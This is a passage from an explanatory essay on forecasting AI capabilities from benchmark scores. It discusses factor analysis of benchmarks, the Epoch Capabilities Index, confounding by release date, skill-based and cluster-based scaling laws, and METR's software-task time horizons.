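|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus one weaker factor |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five factors, the largest with 72% of the shared variance (raw scores) or 41% (log-odds) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor with 75% |
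| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | First component with about half, second borderline |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component with 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Some are shares of the total variance, while others are shares of only the variance the tests have in common. Using fewer tests also raises the figure. With five unrelated tests, the first component would already account for 20% of the total variance.

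Even when tasks share a strong general factor, a system's abilities can be quite uneven. In Ilić and Gignac's data, scores on a typical test had a standard deviation of 20 points. If general ability accounts for 65.6% of the variance, the standard deviation around the prediction is still about 12 points. A forecaster who knew a new system's general ability exactly could easily be off by that much on any single test.

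### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the dominant dimension into a ranking. According to Epoch AI, it joins 41 benchmarks on one scale, which makes it possible to compare systems that have never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula for the score of model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the known scores. The paper's fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs.

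Models tested on more than one benchmark link the benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose all slopes are 1, and an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark. A middling model scores 88% on the easy benchmark, which puts it 2 units above the old model, and 27% on a hard one, which puts the hard benchmark 1 unit above the middling model. A new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit above that benchmark and therefore 4 units above the old model, even though the old and new models were never tested on the same benchmark. If the middling model's developer had trained it specially for the easy benchmark, the estimated gap between old and new would be too large. Using many linking models reduces such errors, unless the errors are all in the same direction.

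The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding a constant to every C and D changes none of the predictions, and adjusting the slopes can offset any stretching of the scale. The paper therefore fixes one benchmark, WinoGrande (a test of working out what a sentence refers to), at difficulty 0 and slope 1.

The main assumption is that one number describes a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that this is false but adopts it for simplicity. The approximation does well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, though the formula was fitted to those same scores. The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Epoch AI now also publishes separate indices for software engineering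 and mathematics.

The index has two further weaknesses for forecasting. First, it uses each benchmark's average score rather than results on single questions, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A skill that many benchmarks happen to test will likewise have more influence on the index. Second, the newest benchmarks tend to look harder than they are, because most models are still on the flat bottom part of the curve, where scores contain little information about difficulty.

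A single scale no longer fits the scores when people take the tests too. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Many AI models do the opposite, and a single ability score can't rank people above those models on one test and below them on the other. A 2026 extension of the index therefore gives every test-taker four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four abilities, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The extension predicted scores left out of the fitting better than a single scale did.

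But the data alone could not determine the four abilities. Only 6% of the table had entries, and repeated fits produced different sets of axes. The runs produced consistent axes only after the analysts added assumptions, including that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything and that each new release in a model series tends to improve on the last. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some of the human groups differently. This is a problem for forecasters because any trend fitted to the results will partly reflect the assumption that models improve.

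### How release dates inflate correlations

Epoch AI reports that the median rank correlation between benchmarks is 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding and 0.68 across categories. A model's coding score therefore seems to be almost as good a guide to its mathematics score as another mathematics test would be, but Epoch advises caution because systems released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

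An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose developers release four systems a year for five years, and the average score on each of two tests, coding and history, rises from 16 in the first year to 33, 50, 67 and 84 in the following years. Each year, one system scores 8 points above average on both tests, one scores 8 below on both, one scores 8 above on coding and 8 below on history, and one does the reverse. Among systems from the same year, knowing a system's coding score doesn't help predict its history score.

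| Years of releases pooled | Correlation between the tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.90 |

The five-year correlation of 0.90 comes entirely from the trend. In general, if a share d of the variance in both tests comes from release date and the tests correlate at c among systems of the same date, the pooled correlation is

r = d + (1 − d)c

In the example, d is 0.90. If the same-year correlation were 0.5 instead of 0, the pooled correlation would be 0.95. A forecaster who looked only at pooled data could hardly tell unrelated tests from closely related ones.

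By the same formula, if release date accounted for 60% of the variance in every benchmark, Epoch's median pooled correlations of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 across them would fall to about 0.48 and 0.20 after removing the effect of release date. Epoch's figures are rank correlations, so the formula applies to them only loosely. The 60% is only an illustration, but it falls within the range for the benchmarks Krakauer examined, where a straight-line trend in release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variance.

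When Krakauer removed that trend, much of the correlation remained. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and the average correlation among the five benchmarks was 0.71. (Krakauer compares this with 0.82 before the correction, but that figure seems to come from a different set of eight benchmarks. A first component with a 90% share on five tests implies an average correlation of about 0.87.) So real benchmarks have more in common than the two tests in the example.

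Some of the correlation that remains after removing a trend in release date is still due to scale. GPT-4 came out four months before Llama 2 70B Chat and did far better overall on the same five tests. The trend doesn't account for that gap, so the difference still makes scores on the tests correlate. Adjusting for parameter count alone has the same weakness, and it lowered Kearns's first eigenvalue by only a fifth.

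Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight systems from the year to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four later ones. The drop from 92% to 80% might be real. The 64% figure is almost worthless as evidence, because random scores for four systems on four tests would give about 60% on average. Krakauer acknowledges that four systems are too few to confirm a change.

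### What to compute instead

A forecaster should correlate what is left over after the scaling law has made its prediction:

1. Convert the scores to log-odds, leaving out tests on which nearly all systems score close to 0% or 100%.
2. Fit each test separately to the variable that the law will use, whether compute, loss or release date.
3. Subtract the fitted values and correlate the remainders across systems.
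4. Repeat this with one system from each model family, and again with only the last year's releases.

Even a weak correlation between the remainders limits how much averaging reduces the error. If systems typically miss the trend by 10 points on each of 40 tests, the average score misses its trend by about 1.6 points when the remainders are uncorrelated and by 4.7 when they correlate at 0.2. Using a pooled correlation of 0.9 instead would give 9.5 points.

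Subtracting the first component, instead of the effect of scale or date, creates negative correlations by arithmetic. With two equally weighted tests, the remainders correlate at exactly −1, whatever the tests measure. With five, the correlations average about −0.25. Krakauer subtracted the first component from five benchmarks, got an average of −0.24, and read the negative correlations as a sign of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but pure noise would have given about the same average. The correlations that remain after removing the date trend are better evidence for specialisation. School mathematics problems correlated at 0.90 with short programming problems, but at 0.47 with graduate-level science questions.

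One year's releases are a small sample. With 20 systems, a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.7. Epoch's comparison includes pairs of benchmarks with as few as five systems in common, and at that size two unrelated tests reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more 12% of the time. Keeping several years of data and removing the trend is usually better than relying on one year, as long as the trend has a sensible shape.

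### Which systems and which tests

The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they demand, object to the whole approach because an ability that every system in the sample has, or that none has, produces no differences in scores and so can't appear as a factor. They blame changing samples of systems and narrow sets of tests for the conflicting results, such as the one factor found in an earlier paper by Ilić, the three in Burnell's and the two in Epoch's.

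The details of those studies support this. Nine of the twelve tests in Ilić and Gignac's study are made from parts of MMLU, and the three knowledge tests among them correlate at 0.98 or 0.99. Burnell's reasoning factor depends heavily on two models. Adding people to the table made a single scale untenable.

The dominant dimension is more robust than the smaller ones. Leaving out any one system rotated Krakauer's first component by less than 6 degrees on five benchmarks and by less than 0.2 degrees on four. The dominant dimension also appears in tables that share few systems or tests. The objection therefore applies mainly to the number of factors and their names.

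Even though the first component is stable, the ADeLe argument still poses a problem for forecasting. Tasks that every current system fails drop out of the analysis, so the analysis can't reveal a cluster of thresholds just beyond the data.

The ADeLe Team instead defines the abilities in advance. Their scheme rates each task on 18 abilities, such as attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and compares the ratings with a system's record. It can describe a task that no system has solved, but experts choose the list of abilities, and if they overlook a skill, more data won't add it.

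### Whether skills will keep moving together

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for the dominant dimension, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do all of the tasks.

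The deep and contingent explanations would make different predictions if developers changed their priorities. Suppose coding and mathematics scores have both risen by 17 points a year, and a developer then stops investing in mathematics. The deep explanation predicts that work on coding will keep raising the mathematics score, while the contingent one predicts that the mathematics score will stall, despite years of almost perfect correlation between the two.

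Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's focus on programming and agent work didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, since developers would have less reason to buy it if skills carried over freely. Neither point is decisive, because specialised training could still carry over well to other tasks, and a second dimension can exist alongside a deep general ability.

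Epoch suggests checking whether scores on an unusual new benchmark follow the general dimension, but notes that outsiders can't tell what is unusual because they don't know what developers trained on. A more direct test would be to train copies of one base model on different skills and measure how much each copy improves at the skills it wasn't trained on. Without such results, a forecaster who extends the common trend to a particular skill is also assuming that developers will keep paying to improve it.

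## Fitting the law through shared skills or groups of similar tasks

Correlation between tasks can help a forecaster fit a scaling law in two main ways. One is to estimate a few skills from many test scores, work out how the skills grow with scale, and convert the predicted skills back into scores. The other is to sort the tasks into groups that improve in the same way and fit a curve to each group. Both methods replace many noisy curves with a few steadier ones, but neither works for a skill that no existing system has.

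### Predicting hard tasks from a few skills

Ruan and colleagues call their method an observational scaling law because it uses models that other people have already trained. They collected the scores of their 77 models on eight common benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. The method has three steps:

1. Run a principal component analysis on the benchmark scores and keep three components. Each model then has three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which stand for its skills.
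2. For each harder task, fit the success rate Y to the skills: log(Y / (1 − Y)) = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α.
3. Within each family of models, fit each skill to training compute C: S = θ log C + ν, where θ and ν differ between families.

The three components account for about 97% of the variation in the benchmark scores. The line in step 3 fits the first component closely (R² above 0.9) and the other two less closely.

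Putting step 3 into step 2 gives each family its own straight line for the log-odds of success. For a task that involves unscrambling words, the line for Meta's Llama 2 family is

log(Y / (1 − Y)) = 2.00 log₁₀(C / 10²¹) − 6.11

Llama 2 7B, trained with 8.4 × 10²² operations, should solve about 9% of the problems. The 70B model, trained with ten times the compute, should solve about 44%.

To test the method, the team fitted the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The test tasks came from a list of abilities that earlier researchers had called emergent, such as answering questions in Persian. For two arithmetic tasks, where many small models already did well, the team fitted the law to even smaller models. The three skills predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. When the team varied which models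 it held out, predictions from the skills had a lower overall error than those from compute in seven of eight comparisons.

The best evidence comes from predictions made in advance. The team published its fitted formulas in May 2024 and four months later checked them against 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts were reasonable and again beat those based on compute, although they were somewhat off for school mathematics problems that models answered without step-by-step reasoning. Forecasts for agent tasks were accurate, but there is less evidence for them, because the only held-out systems were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one suite and GPT-4 on another.

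All these tests used the stronger models' real scores on the easy benchmarks. They show that the relation between easy and hard tasks held as models improved, which is useful when a new model is out but nobody has run the expensive benchmarks on it yet. Forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet also requires predicting its skills from compute, which adds further error.

The relation also depends on correlations that happened to hold among the models in the fit. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, one of the largest weights (34.27) belongs to XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what pronouns refer to. WinoGrande, an English test of the same kind, has a weight of −7.96. If a developer raised a model's XWinograd score by 10 points by adding more foreign-language text to its training data, the formula would raise the predicted success rate at subtraction from 50% to 97%. The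 weights are therefore a poor guide to which skills a task requires.

### Forecasting a larger model in a known family

A developer deciding whether to train a 70-billion-parameter model needs a forecast of its performance. Fitting a separate line to each model family requires models of several sizes, and most families have few. Ruan and colleagues found that forecasting from compute within one family typically requires at least five models. Even then, the two families they tried, Qwen1.5 and OPT, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

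Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduce the number of models needed by assuming that families differ only in their starting level. Let s be the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. The level of skill k for a model in family f is

θₖ = α_fk + β₁ₖ log s + β₂ₖ log t + β₃ₖ (log s)(log t)

The β values are the same for every family. Only α, the family's efficiency at turning resources into that skill, has to come from the family's own results. A loading matrix Λ then links the skills to the benchmarks. The predicted score on benchmark j is

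score = γⱼ + (1 − γⱼ) / (1 + e^−(Σ Λⱼₖθₖ + bⱼ))

where γⱼ is the score from guessing and bⱼ sets how easy the benchmark is. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Estimate β, Λ and b from all the families with published scores.
2. Find the new family's α from the scores of its smallest model on all the benchmarks.
3. Put in the planned number of parameters and tokens to get the larger model's skills.
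4. Convert the skills into benchmark scores with Λ and b.

(In practice, one optimisation does the first two steps together.)

Suppose there is only one skill, and it rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in parameters. A family's 8-billion-parameter model has a skill of 0.5, so an 80-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of data should have a skill of 1.5. On a benchmark with a loading of 1.2 and b = −1, the predicted score rises from 40% to 69%. On a harder one with a loading of 2 and b = −3, it rises from 12% to 50%. An error in the estimated skill shifts both forecasts in the same direction, so averaging over many benchmarks doesn't remove it. If the small model's skill is really 0.8, the larger model should score 76% on the first benchmark and 65% on the second.

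Sharing skills reduces the number of parameters to fit. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters. A law based on compute, with a separate starting level for every combination of family and benchmark, has 396.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with data from 30 model families. They hid all but the smallest model in a family, predicted the scores of the larger ones, and repeated this for other families. Sloth often beat laws based on compute. Its average error was similar to or lower than that of a version that fitted a separate curve in parameters and tokens to each benchmark. The results were much the same when Sloth could use the two smallest models. So a few shared skills can replace a dozen separate curves without losing accuracy. The tests are weaker evidence that sharing skills makes forecasts much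 better, because much of Sloth's advantage over the compute laws may come from treating parameters and tokens separately.

Sloth gives a single number for each forecast. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, extend the approach to give a range. They treat each family's starting skills as a draw from a normal distribution and let the skills be correlated, so that a family that is unusually good at logic may also tend to be good at mathematics. They also assume that real scores scatter around the predicted score μ with variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + φ), where φ differs between benchmarks. To find the prediction interval for a new model, they:

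1. draw a set of values for the law's parameters, allowing for the uncertainty in the fit;
2. draw the family's starting skills, given the scores of its smaller models;
3. calculate the expected score and draw an actual score around it;
4. repeat this many times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

The data covered 285 models in 170 families. A standard criterion that balances fit against complexity favoured four skills. To make the skills interpretable, the team tied each one to a benchmark that it assumed measures only that skill: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for following instructions, HellaSwag for common sense, and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language.

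The team then predicted the scores of larger models, such as Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B. The fit had included smaller models from the same families. Nearly all the 95% intervals contained the observed score. Most were narrow, but those for GPQA and for MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, were wide. Most of the width came from scatter that the skills don't explain, so fitting the same law to more models wouldn't narrow the intervals much.

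This is encouraging, but it can't show that the intervals are right 95% of the time. The ten test models the paper names come from only six series, and four of the ten are chat versions of others on the list. The law also assumes that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated once it has accounted for a family's skills. That is doubtful for pairs such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which cover similar material. If benchmarks share errors, an interval for the average of all 12 would be too narrow, even if the interval for a single benchmark were about right. A forecaster who wants the average should at least use the same draw of the skills for every benchmark in each repetition, so that errors in the skills don't cancel artificially.

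The two laws differ on mathematics, although Cai and colleagues built on the Sloth dataset and the two papers share several authors. In Sloth, the mathematics benchmarks belong mainly to a "reasoning" skill that depends mostly on model size. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²² operations, Sloth's best model for reasoning has 31 billion parameters and 0.18 trillion training tokens. In Cai and colleagues' law, mathematics depends more on data. For a budget about twice as large, the best model for mathematics has 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

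Part of the disagreement comes from how the laws divide up the skills. The later law separates mathematics from logic, and its best model for logic is also a large one trained on little data. As in factor analysis, the scores don't determine the axes, which is harmless when the forecaster only wants scores. But these two laws could give very different forecasts for a small model trained on a huge amount of text. A forecaster should distrust both laws for models far from the usual combinations of size and data.

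### Whether better skill estimates give better forecasts

Kearns objects that principal components mix the quirks of each test into the "skills", which may then not carry over to new tasks. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, combines factor analysis with a scaling law. In this model, parameter count influences the skills, and each test has its own error term.

He compared this model with an observational scaling law on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, whose average correlation is 0.64. For each task, he estimated five skills from the other 18 tasks, fitted the task's weights to the 80% of models that did worst on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The baseline was a simple law based on parameter count. The table gives the mean squared error on a transformed version of the scores.

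| Method | Average error | Error without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |
| Observational scaling law | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.56 | 2.35 |

The structured model had the lower average error and was more accurate on 12 of the 19 tasks, but this is too little evidence to establish that it predicts better. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. About 70% of the gap in average error comes from a single task, "temporal sequences", which involves working out when someone could have done something. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.64, but his test ignores the fact that both methods predicted the same tasks. Comparing them task by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant. The large number of models (4,395) doesn't help much, because the comparison covers only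 19 tasks.

Both methods beat parameter count on all 19 tasks, so the evidence for using skills is much stronger than the evidence for a particular way of estimating them. But parameter count was a weak baseline because it leaves out training data, while the skill-based methods could use the test models' scores on 18 related tasks.

Kearns left ordinary factor analysis out of the forecasting test, so it's still unknown whether it or the structured model would forecast better. He compared the two only on how well they described the existing scores. The structured model did better on measures that penalise complexity, while factor analysis fit the data slightly better on the others.

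### Fitting groups of similar tasks

A forecaster can avoid estimating skills by grouping tasks that improve in the same way. An early example appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted how well it would do on HumanEval, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups according to how well smaller models did on them. For each group it fitted

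−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

Predictions were close for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

The hardest problems are difficult to include because the formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is minus infinity if a small model never solves a problem. A pass rate of one in a million takes too many attempts to measure. The formula also predicts the average of the logarithms rather than the average score. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its average score is 50%, but converting the average logarithm back into a pass rate gives 30%. The two agree only when the problems in a group have similar pass rates.

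Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, turn this idea into a general method called Clustering on Difficulty. The team, from ByteDance, trained a series of small models with the same recipe and used them to forecast a 70-billion-parameter model. The method works as follows:

1. Ask each small model every question 100 times. List each question's pass rates in order of model size.
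2. Put questions with similar lists into the same cluster. Limit how widely the lists in a cluster can differ, require a minimum number of questions, and set aside questions that fit nowhere.
3. Fit a curve to each cluster's average score, and drop clusters without a usable trend.
4. Extrapolate the remaining curves to the large model's compute and average them, giving larger clusters more weight.
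5. Convert this average into a score for the whole benchmark.

The curve in step 3 comes from the power law for loss. If the loss on the right answer is L, the model gives that answer with probability e^−L. Suppose L falls with compute as aC^−b + c. With a guessing rate of g, the score is then

y(C) = g + (1 − g) e^−(aC^−b + c)

This is exact only if every question in the cluster has the same loss. Otherwise the average of e^−L is higher than e^−μ, where μ is the average loss, by about e^−μσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the loss. For the two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10%, the correction raises the estimate from 30% to 48%, close to the true 50%. (The paper prints the correction as σ²/2μ, which would give 80%, but its conclusion that clusters should be narrow still holds.)

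Xu and colleagues keep a cluster if a is above 1, b is above 0.1 and c is between 0 and 1. A cluster with a low a or b hardly improves, and c sets the ceiling on its score. If guessing adds nothing, the score levels off at 90% when c = 0.1 and at 37% when c = 1.

The final conversion uses a smooth rising curve that maps 0% on the kept questions to 0% on the whole benchmark, and 100% to 100%. The team expects a model that does better on the kept questions to do better overall, because the dropped questions are usually of the same types.

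Across eight benchmarks, including MATH, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, the forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 1.55 percentage points. This error covers the full benchmarks, so dropping questions didn't make the test easier. The team also formed the clusters without looking at the large model's results. But all eight forecasts are for the same model. If its training had gone unusually well or badly, most of the forecasts would have been off in the same direction, and we can't tell from one model how often that happens.

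The method also uses the small models' scores twice, to form the clusters and to fit their curves. Asking each question 100 times removes most of the randomness in individual answers, but not the randomness in a training run. If one small model happens to learn a skill early, that can create a cluster of questions and then distort the curve fitted to it.

### Easy and hard questions that move in opposite directions

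Grouping can also reveal trends that cancel in the average. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on MMLU and split its 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave the right option relative to the others. On the hardest questions, scores first fell and then rose as models got larger. On the easiest, they rose, fell and rose again.

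For a while the two trends offset each other. If the score on the easy half of a suite rises from 40% to 50% while the score on the hard half falls from 20% to 10%, the average stays at 30%. Later, when both halves improve, the average climbs quickly, so a forecaster who looks only at the average will see a plateau followed by a jump. Wu and Lo found these opposite trends in six datasets, including the Persian questions and arithmetic.

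A hard question can mislead a model that has learned only part of what it needs. One MMLU question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave the right answer an average probability of 18%, less than the 25% expected from guessing. They gave 29% to the answer that would be right without the word "doesn't". A slightly better model may choose that answer more often, until it learns to handle the negation. Wu and Lo suggest that a known effect called double descent explains the rise and fall on easy questions. In double descent, models that grow past a certain size first fit their data too closely and then improve again.

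Some of the pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. The ranking used the scores of models below the jump, and the plot shows the same models' scores. The smallest models score close to chance on every question, so the "hard" group will tend to contain questions on which somewhat larger models happened to score below chance, and the "easy" group those on which they happened to score above it. In models not used for the sorting, both groups' scores would move back towards the average. The negation example suggests that some of the pattern is real, and sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the other half would show how much.

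Wu and Lo use the opposite trends to forecast the jump, in a method they call Slice-and-Sandwich:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard thirds, using only models below the jump.
2. Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in log compute to the easy third and a second-degree polynomial to the hard third.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the result into accuracy with a straight line fitted to the smaller models, and shift it to match their average accuracy.

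On MMLU, arithmetic and the Persian questions, this method came closer to the later scores than an S-curve fitted to overall accuracy. But it relied on hindsight. The jump was located by eye from the full data, and the degrees of the polynomials were chosen to match shapes already visible there. In a real forecast, nobody knows whether the largest model so far is just below a jump or far from one. A fifth-degree polynomial can also rise or fall very steeply just outside the data. The grouping is therefore more useful for diagnosis than the polynomials are for forecasting. When a suite's average is flat, a forecaster should check whether its easy and hard tasks are also flat when taken separately.

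### Choosing between skills and groups

The choice depends first on what data the forecaster has. Skill-based laws can use published scores, so outsiders can fit them. They also don't need many models, if the models are chosen well. When Ruan and colleagues chose 12 of their 47 smaller models to cover a wide range of skills, the forecasts were about as good as with all 47, whereas randomly chosen models gave much worse results. Clustering on Difficulty requires results on every question from a series of models trained in the same way. Making 100 attempts at each of 12,000 questions with eight small models produces 9.6 million answers. In practice, only developers can use the method.

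A developer whose small models share a recipe with the large one gets a more controlled comparison, because differences between families don't enter the forecast. An outsider who uses scores from many families has to assume that every family improves with scale at the same rate, as Sloth does, or find enough models to estimate each family's rate separately. Cai and colleagues list family-specific rates as future work.

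Fitting a separate curve to each group doesn't make the forecast errors independent, since the same few small models determine every curve. A developer can estimate how correlated the errors are by leaving out one small model at a time, refitting all the groups and checking whether their forecasts move together.

Both methods fail when the next system gains a skill that all the earlier ones lacked. As the ADeLe Team's objection implies, no factor will represent that skill, so a law based on the old skills may predict continued failure on tasks that the new system can do. Clustering groups the tasks that need the new skill with those that show no trend and drops them all, but this at least gives the forecaster a list of tasks whose future is unknown.

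New skills don't always come from greater scale. In Sloth, training models to follow requests changed the instruction-following skill much more than differences in parameters or training tokens did. If a developer introduced such training only in a family's largest model, a forecast based on the earlier models would miss its effect. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore treat a family's chat versions as a separate family, but that works only once at least one chat version exists.

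Dropping tasks without a trend also creates a selection effect. The remaining tasks have improved steadily, so their curves make progress look more predictable than it is. Suppose a forecaster keeps 120 of 200 tasks and predicts that the next system will solve 80% of them. Those tasks would contribute 48 percentage points to the suite's score. If the system solves 10% of the dropped tasks, as the small models did, the suite's score is 52%. If the dropped tasks share a threshold and the new system has passed it, the score could be as high as 88%. A conversion curve fitted to smaller models gives a single number in between and doesn't show how much the score depends on the dropped tasks.

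The dropped tasks may also be the ones most likely to cause a jump. Clustering on Difficulty keeps only clusters whose scores rise steadily with model size, so it would discard hard questions like those Wu and Lo describe, on which models get worse before they get better. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 left out the 15 hardest programming problems, which a forecaster interested in new abilities would care about most.

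Skill-based laws can have this problem too. When Ruan and colleagues extended their test to a newer set of benchmarks, they left out two on which existing open models did too poorly. They also added larger models to the fit for GPQA and MATH, because too few of the smaller ones scored above guessing. Cai and colleagues kept the benchmarks that were hard to predict and gave them wide intervals, which is more informative. Someone using groups can similarly report the share of tasks dropped and the suite's score if the next system solves none or all of the dropped tasks. In the example, that range is 48% to 88%.

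## A worked case: METR's suite of timed software tasks

METR's time-horizon trend is probably the most widely quoted forecast built on a task suite, and it has most of the difficulties described so far. Its tasks come in families, each system attempts each task several times, one number summarizes many skills, and few tasks are hard enough to test the newest systems. A METR team including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) introduced the measure in March of that year, when the best systems had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes. The trend, which uses only release dates as input, showed that figure doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

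### The tasks and their lengths

Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite that METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks: 66 very short ones, 157 from a collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench. A typical task is to write a particular function or train a classifier, and a program scores the result. The shortest tasks take a person a second, and the longest take between 20 and 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 79 task families.

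To set each task's length, METR recruited software engineers, timed their attempts (usually about four per task), and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If one engineer succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task's length is two hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no valid human time, often because too few people had succeeded. Estimates are much more common among long tasks, and METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

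The lengths are therefore rough. METR calculates that 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. Averaging four attempts would narrow the factor of three to about 1.6. But most of the longest tasks have only an expert's estimate, so the lengths are least certain in the range where the newest systems' horizons lie.

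### From passes and failures to a time horizon

METR fits a separate logistic curve to each system's results. If t is the task's length, h the system's 50% time horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4.

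METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those figures correspond to h = 289 minutes and β ≈ 0.585:

80% horizon = 289 × (1/4)^(1/0.585) = 289 × 0.0935 ≈ 27 minutes

The same curve gives a 96% chance of success on a one-minute task, 72% on a one-hour task and 28% on a 24-hour task. So a system with a horizon of almost five hours would fail more than a quarter of the tasks that take a person one hour.

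Because the curve has only two parameters, results on much longer tasks also affect the 80% horizon. METR (2026) notes that a system can lower its own 80% horizon by getting better at hard tasks. For example, a system with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 has an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. If its successor improves only on long tasks, the fit might change to h = 200 minutes and β = 0.7. The 50% horizon would then rise by two thirds, but the 80% horizon would drop to about 28 minutes, even though the successor is no worse at anything. METR says that a more flexible curve would be better, and that it kept the simple one partly because people can understand it.

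### Weights and intervals

METR gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of 16, each task gets a weight of 1/4, so the family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. By the design-effect formula, this is correct if the intraclass correlation is 0.2. A family of four counts as two tasks, which is correct if the correlation is 0.33. The rule is a compromise between treating every task as independent and treating every family as a single task. Repeated runs of a task get no extra weight, because the fit uses a system's success rate on each task.

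METR's three-level bootstrap gives wide intervals. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or 16 months of progress at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimates for systems since 2023. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remained that could put an upper limit on its ability. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

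Adding long tasks makes the estimates less uncertain. Time Horizon 1.1 has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more as the first version. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on the old suite and 2.3 times on the new one.

Checking whether two systems' intervals overlap is a poor way to compare them here, because METR resamples separately for each system even though they took the same tasks. On the new suite, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729) and GPT-5 has one of 214 minutes (117 to 480). Much of the error behind these intervals is common to both systems and would cancel in a direct comparison.

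### How far METR's own choices move the results

In March 2026 METR found a mistake in its program. A penalty on steep curves had made every fitted curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent systems' horizons by up to 20%. METR then checked how much its other choices mattered, and the table shows their effects on recent systems.

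| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | Not stated separately |
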